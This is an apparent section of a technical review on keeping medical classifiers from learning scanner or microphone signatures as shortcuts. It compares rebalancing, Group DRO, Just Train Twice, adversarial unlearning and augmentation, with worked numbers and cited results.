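| Training | Convolutional network, linked noise | Convolutional network, clean speech | wav2vec 2.0, linked noise | wav2vec 2.0, clean speech |
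|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 54.1% | 98.1% | 70.3% |
| Equalised, noise known | 70.5% | 68.3% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| Equalised, noise estimated | 76.3% | 67.4% | 86.3% | 77.3% |

Equalising the noise improved accuracy on clean speech and removed most of the false advantage on linked noise. With estimated noise, a gap of about nine percentage points remained, which the researchers attribute to imperfect copying of the noise when it was joined and repeated. But when speech was 10,000 times as powerful as noise, equalising reduced the convolutional network's accuracy on clean speech from 77.2% to 69.7%, while wav2vec 2.0 did slightly better with it.

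This method needs the diagnosis only for the training recordings, so it does not leak the test diagnoses, as ComBat does when the diagnosis is protected. But it equalises only sounds added to the speech. A microphone that exaggerates high frequencies changes the recorded voice, and adding noise from the other group does not undo that.

Ordinary speech enhancement tries to remove the noise instead. Amiri and Kodrasi argue that it distorts speech in ways that depend on the noise it removes, so two groups with different noise would have different distortions. A classifier could then learn the distortions. They did not test this, but it is one possible reason why silences in the denoised ADReSSo recordings still predicted Alzheimer's disease slightly better than chance.

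### Translating images between scanners

A more ambitious approach is to train a network to redraw each image as though another scanner had made it. Such a network can change texture and local contrast, which a single brightness curve can't. Many of these systems are generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real images made by the target scanner.

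This kind of training can add or erase signs of disease if the two scanners recorded different groups of patients. In the invented cancer dataset, 75% of the people scanned at the clinic had cancer, compared with 25% at the screening centre. A network that translated the clinic's scans into the screening centre's style could make them more convincing by erasing tumours, which are rarer in the target images. To match the target rate exactly, it would have to erase tumours from the scans of 250 of the 375 cancer patients. Translation in the other direction could add tumours to the scans of healthy people. Either result could look realistic, so a viewer would need the original scans to notice the change.

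Training on paired scans reduces this risk, because the correct output for each image is known and an erased tumour counts as an error. But a translator that preserves anatomy can still leave part of the scanner's signature in the image. Souza and colleagues note that keeping an image's structure may also keep the scanner's geometric distortions, and suggest correcting those separately during or after the scan.

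## Balancing the data and training models to ignore the machine

Developers can also leave the device signature in the data and either make it useless for predicting the diagnosis or train the model to ignore it. The most dependable approach is to prevent a link between machine and diagnosis when collecting the data.

### Assigning people to machines

In a new study, researchers can choose at random which machine records each person. Machine and diagnosis are then unrelated on average, but a small study can still end up unbalanced by chance. With n people, phi (the correlation between machine and diagnosis) varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so in a study of 40 people it would fall outside ±0.31 about 5% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by assigning people in blocks. They randomly send two of every four patients to each machine, and do the same with every four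 healthy people.

The order of recording matters too, because a machine's readings can drift. Suppose one machine records 100 healthy people and then 100 patients while its readings rise steadily by 10 units in total. The drift alone would make the patients' average about 5 units higher. If healthy people and patients alternated, the difference would be about 0.05 units. The ovarian cancer researchers who ran all their healthy samples before their cancer samples had no protection against drift. Strict alternation can coincide with another regular pattern, such as switching between two sample trays, so a random order within small blocks is safer.

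Researchers should also record the individual machine, its software version, its settings and the date, so they can check later whether any of these is linked to the diagnosis.

Hospitals can rarely assign patients to machines at random in routine care, since urgent cases go to whichever machine is free. But researchers who recruit healthy volunteers for comparison can usually choose where to scan them, and can match the mix of machines used for the patients.

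### Rebalancing data already collected

Suppose the invented cancer dataset had a stronger link between scanner and diagnosis, with a phi of 0.8:

| | Cancer | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's scanner | 450 | 50 |
| Screening centre's scanner | 50 | 450 |

Undersampling means discarding cases at random until every cell has 50. This brings phi to 0 but leaves only 200 of the 1,000 cases. Reweighting keeps them all and changes how much each one counts in training:

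weight = P(y)P(d) / P(y, d)

y is the diagnosis and d is the device. The numerator is the share of the data a cell would hold if diagnosis and device were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually holds. The weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 in the large cells and 0.25/0.05 = 5 in the small ones, so each cell counts as 250 people.

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

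effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

When the classes and the machines are equal in size, as here, reweighting n cases leaves an effective sample of n(1 − phi²) and undersampling leaves n(1 − phi). For the 1,000 cases, that is 750 and 500 at a phi of 0.5, and about 40 and 20 at 0.98. Under either method, the model still learns how cancer looks on the screening centre's scanner only from the few cancer patients scanned there. Oversampling, which repeats the rare cases, has much the same effect as reweighting and adds no new patients.

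Discarding data can make a model less accurate. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained networks to estimate people's age from brain scans in three studies. When they cut each study to 452 scans, the size of the smallest, the average error on the largest study rose from 3.2 to 5.3 years. They made the cut to equalise the sizes of the studies rather than to break a link between study and age, so the result shows only the effect of having fewer scans.

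Reweighting has a different weakness. Once a large network has memorised its training data, which it can do, its loss is close to zero on every case, so multiplying the loss on some cases by, say, five has little effect on training.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, treats each combination of diagnosis and device as a group and trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

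worst-group loss = the largest of the groups' average losses

Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.1 on the two large groups in the table above and 1.0 on the two small ones, while another has a loss of 0.3 on all four. Ordinary training selects the first model because its overall average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19, compared with 0.3 for the second. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, so it selects the second model, where that loss is 0.3 instead of 1.0.

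In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that this works only if something stops the network from memorising its training data. They used two sets of photographs. In Waterbirds, the background usually matched the type of bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 photographs showed blond men. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

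| How training was limited | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Without a strong limit, both kinds of training fitted nearly every training photograph, so Group DRO had little left to improve. When a strong limit kept the network from fitting everything, ordinary training did poorly on the rare groups, which barely affect the average, and Group DRO did better on them. With early stopping, average accuracy was one to three percentage points lower under Group DRO than under ordinary training.

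The groups here were based on background and gender. A medical dataset with 19 scanner models and two diagnoses would have 38 groups, and the worst group might contain only a handful of people, whose peculiarities would then strongly influence the training.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Group DRO needs to know which machine made every training image. Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, introduced, does not. It has two stages:

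1. Train an ordinary model for a short time and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model in which each of those examples counts many times.

In the table with a phi of 0.8, a first model that used only the scanner would misclassify exactly the 100 people in the small cells. Counting each of them nine times in the second stage would balance the table, even if nobody had recorded which scanner was used.

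On Waterbirds, the method raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. The first model misclassified 87.5% of the worst group's training examples on Waterbirds. Those examples made up 19% of its mistakes but about 1% of the training data.

Just Train Twice still needs group labels for the validation set, the separate examples that developers use to choose settings such as the length of the first stage. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. The labelled set can be small. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with only 119 validation photographs, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

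The method also depends on the first model making informative mistakes. If that model trains for too long, it can memorise the rare cases and leave the second stage nothing to emphasise, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out. A very strong shortcut leaves few mistakes too. At a phi of 0.98, a model that used only the scanner would misclassify 10 of 1,000 people. If the link between scanner and diagnosis were perfect but the records gave 10 people the wrong diagnosis, those 10 would be the model's only mistakes, and the second stage would train hardest on those incorrect labels.

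*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The shortcut was the presence of tubes or other medical equipment in the image. In each class, about 98% of the training images followed the link between equipment and diagnosis. Worst-group accuracy was 35.6% with ordinary training, 57.3% with Just Train Twice and 71.0% with simple group weights. The ordinary and weighted classifiers used the same pretrained encoder, so the improvement between them came from the weights. Just Train Twice used a different network, so its lower score doesn't prove that the method is worse. The paper's own, more elaborate method reached 73.0%, only slightly more than group weights.

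The researchers had no complete set of labels for the shortcut, a tube visible in some images, so they estimated the labels from a few examples. An expert labelled some images with the tube and some without it, drawn evenly from both diagnoses. The researchers averaged the encoder's features for each group and assigned every other image to the group with the more similar average. Developers who know the scanner for only part of a dataset could try the same approach, though a scanner's trace may be harder to find than a tube.

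Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Many methods needed group labels, and the validation sets contained too few rare cases to choose settings reliably. A random sample of 100 people from the table above would include about five from each small cell, so the result for one person would change that cell's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The most consistent method in their tests was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds artificially altered images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Bender helped develop this method, so a test by another group would be useful.

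### Training an encoder to hide the machine

Adversarial training tries to keep the device signature out of the model's features. It works as follows:

1. A shared encoder turns each recording into a list of features.
2. A label head predicts the diagnosis from these features, and a device head predicts the machine from the same features.
3. Training adjusts each head to reduce its own loss, L_y for the diagnosis and L_d for the device.
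4. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce L_y and increase L_d.

The last step uses a reversed gradient. A gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The device head uses its gradient normally, but the software multiplies it by −λ before passing it back to the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to minimise:

L_y − λL_d

Suppose a small increase in one of the encoder's parameters lowers L_y at a rate of 0.3 and L_d at a rate of 0.5, so it makes both the diagnosis and the device easier to predict. The combined loss then changes at a rate of −0.3 + 0.5λ. If λ is 0.2, this rate is −0.2, and training increases the parameter. If λ is 1, it is +0.2, and training decreases the parameter, which makes the device harder to predict but also loses some information about the diagnosis.

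Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness against the channel effect in pathological voice detection*, built such a system to detect voice disorders from a single sustained vowel. They had 183 recordings from a high-quality microphone and 72 from an iPhone, and tested on 36 of the iPhone recordings. They scored the system by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of its alarms are correct as it finds more of the cases. Guessing would score about 0.72, the share of test speakers with a disorder.

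| Training | Score on iPhone recordings |
|---|---|
| Microphone only | 0.845 |
| iPhone only | 0.851 |
| Microphone, then final layer retrained on iPhone | 0.902 |
| Adversarial, without iPhone diagnoses | 0.946 |
| Adversarial, with iPhone diagnoses | 0.952 |

The fourth method needed iPhone recordings but not the speakers' diagnoses, so it is easier to adapt a detector to a new phone. However, the test included only 10 healthy speakers. About 72% of the speakers on each device had a disorder, so the device could not have been a shortcut. The experiment instead tested adaptation to an unfamiliar device, under the conditions that suit this method best.

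### "Unlearning" the scanner

A reversed gradient can fail because it trains the encoder to make the device head wrong rather than uncertain. When Dinsdale and colleagues tried it on brain scans from two studies, the device head identified the correct study only 7.2% of the time. Swapping its answers would have given 92.8% accuracy, so the source could still be identified from the features.

Their own method, which they call unlearning, alternates three steps. The first trains the encoder and label head to predict age. The second trains the device head while the encoder stays fixed. The third keeps the device head fixed and adjusts the encoder until the head gives every scanner the same probability. With N scanners, the third step minimises:

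confusion loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

With three scanners, this loss is 1.10 when each probability is one third. It rises to 3.08 when the head gives one scanner 98% and the others 1% each, whether or not that answer is correct, so training no longer rewards confident mistakes.

The researchers tested the method on brain scans from UK Biobank, OASIS and Whitehall II, which had used different scanners. As a control, they trained a network that weighted the studies equally but did no unlearning. The table gives the average error in years and how often a classifier identified the scanner from the features (chance is 33%).

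| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall II | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Equal importance | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Equal importance and unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Unlearning hid the scanner from this classifier without making the age estimates much worse. The control did nearly as well on the two smaller studies, so most of the improvement there came from giving them equal importance. In a dataset from 16 scanners, some with only 27 training scans, unlearning reduced the accuracy of scanner identification from 55.9% to 6.4%, close to the 6.25% expected by chance.

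The position of the device head in the network also matters. Dinsdale and colleagues first attached it to the most compressed layer of a network that outlines brain tissue. A separate classifier could still identify the scanner perfectly from the final layer, probably because some connections bypass the compressed layer. When they attached the device head to the final layer instead, the classifier's accuracy fell to 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the outlines were more accurate.

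### Independence within each diagnosis

Hiding the device completely is the wrong goal when the proportion of sick people really differs between devices. In the original invented dataset, 75% of the people on the clinic's scanner had cancer, compared with 25% on the screening centre's, so even a perfect detector would predict cancer more often for people on the clinic's scanner.

If the features contained no information about which scanner was used, the model would have to give positive results at the same rate, p, on both scanners. Its error rate would be at least |0.75 − p| at the clinic and |p − 0.25| at the screening centre. These add up to at least 0.5, so the average error would be at least 25%, however easy the cancers were to see. With equal classes and equal numbers on each scanner, the highest possible accuracy when phi is positive is 1 − phi/2, which is 60% when phi is 0.8.

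*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this limit and gives an example where forcing features to match fails even though both sources have the same proportion of positives. In the first source, values run from −1 to 0 and the upper half are positive. In the second, they run from 1 to 2 and the lower half are positive. Adding 1 to the first set and subtracting 1 from the second makes both run from 0 to 1, so the sources become indistinguishable. But a value of 0.8 is then positive in the first source and negative in the second, and any rule that classifies one source correctly will misclassify the other.

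A better target is for predictions to be independent of the device among people with the same diagnosis, which is the condition Spisak's partial confounder test checks in a finished model. A perfect cancer detector meets this condition. To train for it, developers can use one device-predicting head for patients and another for healthy people, so that neither head can use the diagnosis to guess the machine. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) likewise proposes matching features within each class.

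Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that whether a model should be independent of the machine overall or within each class depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. When the label causes the features, as a tumour changes a scan, they recommend independence within each class. When the features cause the label, as the text of a review affects how many readers call it helpful, overall independence can be right, depending on how the unwanted link arose. Enforcing the wrong kind can discard useful information.

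Dinsdale and colleagues' results support this approach, although their model predicted age instead of disease. They selected scans so that the ages in UK Biobank and OASIS overlapped by only 10 years, which made the study a strong clue to age. Ordinary training gave average errors of 9.7 and 13.6 years on the two studies' full age ranges. Training the model to ignore the scanner reduced the errors to 4.2 and 4.3 years when the unlearning step used everyone's scans, and to 3.9 and 4.0 years when it used only scans from people in the overlapping age range.

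The choice of people to use for unlearning mattered more when the researchers tried to remove sex from the features, using data chosen so that 80% of the younger people were female and 80% of the older people were male. Unlearning sex on everyone made training unstable within about five passes through the data. Unlearning it on a subset in which sex and age were unrelated worked, reducing a classifier's accuracy at identifying sex from 95% to 54%. For studies of a disease, the researchers suggest unlearning the scanner only on healthy people, which assumes that the scanner leaves the same trace in patients' images.

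Training a model to make its scores independent of the machine within each diagnosis would discourage it from scoring the clinic's cancers higher even if they really were more advanced. Individual predictions could also still depend on the machine, because the condition applies only to groups. Suppose one patient scores 0.4 on the first scanner and 0.8 on the second, while another scores 0.8 and then 0.4. The group has the same set of scores on both scanners, but each patient's score changes. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) showed that meeting the group condition gives no information about how close a model comes to giving each individual the same answer. Scanning the same patients on both machines can test this directly.

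### A comparison on simulated acquisition noise

Müller and Berens provide the closest recent comparison to a device shortcut. They trained networks to find drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, in eye scans. To imitate a difference in image acquisition, they weakened a narrow band of spatial frequencies in some scans. This filter was linked to the diagnosis, and 95% of the training images followed the link, a correlation (phi) of about 0.9. They then tested the networks on data with the link reversed. They also measured how accurately a probe could detect the filter from the features meant for diagnosis, where chance is 50%.

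| Training | AUROC with link reversed | Filter detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.97 | 53% |

Rebalancing here meant oversampling the rare combinations. The last three methods split the features into one part for the disease and one for the filter, then penalise statistical dependence between the parts. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure this dependence. Penalising it while disease and filter are linked can also remove signs of disease, which may be why distance correlation did so much better after rebalancing. Mutual information did well without rebalancing but took 76 minutes to train, compared with 10 for distance correlation with rebalancing.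 Fay and colleagues also used mutual information in their experiment with British and German brain scans. When they reversed the link between sex and cohort, their network's accuracy at predicting sex fell by less than 0.1% instead of 15%.

The rebalanced network encoded the filter almost as strongly as the ordinary one but relied on it much less, like the photoacoustic networks trained on balanced data. The adversarial network was trained with a device head that learned to find the filter, yet a separate probe still detected it 76% of the time. Adversarial training removes only the device information that its own device head can detect. Dinsdale and colleagues measured what remained by training the same device head further, so a more capable probe might have identified the scanner more often than theirs.

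The ranking of methods is uncertain because results varied between training runs. Across five runs, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.15 for ordinary training and 0.09 for rebalancing, so the gap between rebalancing and adversarial training is weak evidence that either is better. In a test on chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the shortcut, rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.84, while adversarial training reached only 0.64. A real scanner also leaves several traces at once, which may be harder to remove than the trace of one artificial filter.

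### Varying the images during training

Augmentation means randomly altering training data, for example by adding noise, blurring or compressing images, or changing their brightness. If the alterations are unrelated to the diagnosis, they can make a device's trace too unreliable for the model to use.

The two scanners in the earlier example had noise with standard deviations of 5.0 and 5.1, which a network could easily tell apart. Their variances (the squares of these numbers) are 25 and 26.01. Suppose the developers add independent noise to every training image, with a variance drawn uniformly between 0 and 25 for each image. The total variance runs from 25 to 50 for one scanner and from 26.01 to 51.01 for the other. These ranges overlap by 96%, so even a network that measured the noise level perfectly would identify the scanner from it only about 52% of the time.

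Developers can also simulate devices by filtering speech to imitate many microphones, or by computing several versions of a CT image from the same raw measurements with different kernels. They have to treat both classes alike, because adding more noise to one class would create a new shortcut. Strong added noise can hide faint signs of disease.

Augmentation covers only the differences that someone thought to include. Adding random noise doesn't hide a colour cast, for example. Ramos and colleagues tried randomly changing colour and blur, but this had less effect on camera traces than on processing traces. Few developers would think to simulate a fault like the mistimed sensors in one of the photoacoustic units.

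### When each class came from a different machine

None of these methods can solve the problem when one machine recorded every patient and another recorded every healthy person. Undersampling would leave no examples, and reweighting would require dividing by zero for the two empty combinations of machine and diagnosis. Group DRO would have only two groups, which are the same as the two classes. In Just Train Twice, a first model that used only the machine would make no mistakes, so there would be no examples to upweight for the second model. Adversarial training that removed all information about the machine would also remove the diagnosis and reduce accuracy to 50%. Training for independence within each diagnosis would change nothing, because each diagnosis has only one machine.

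Suppose patients recorded on machine A average 5 on some measurement and healthy people recorded on machine B average 0. The difference could come entirely from the disease, entirely from the machine, or from any other combination of the two effects that adds up to 5. These explanations all fit the data equally well, and recording more patients on A and more healthy people on B would not help distinguish them.

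New data can separate the machine's effect from the disease's. For example, if patients average 5 on machine A and healthy people average 0 on machine B, researchers can record 25 healthy people on machine A. If those people average 3, the machine adds about 3 and the disease about 2. If individuals vary with a standard deviation of 1, the average for the 25 people has a standard error of 0.2. Splitting the difference this way assumes that the machine changes patients' measurements as much as healthy people's, which researchers can check only by recording some patients on machine B. Sometimes outside knowledge can replace new recordings, for instance if engineers have measured the same test object on both machines and know how the readings differ.
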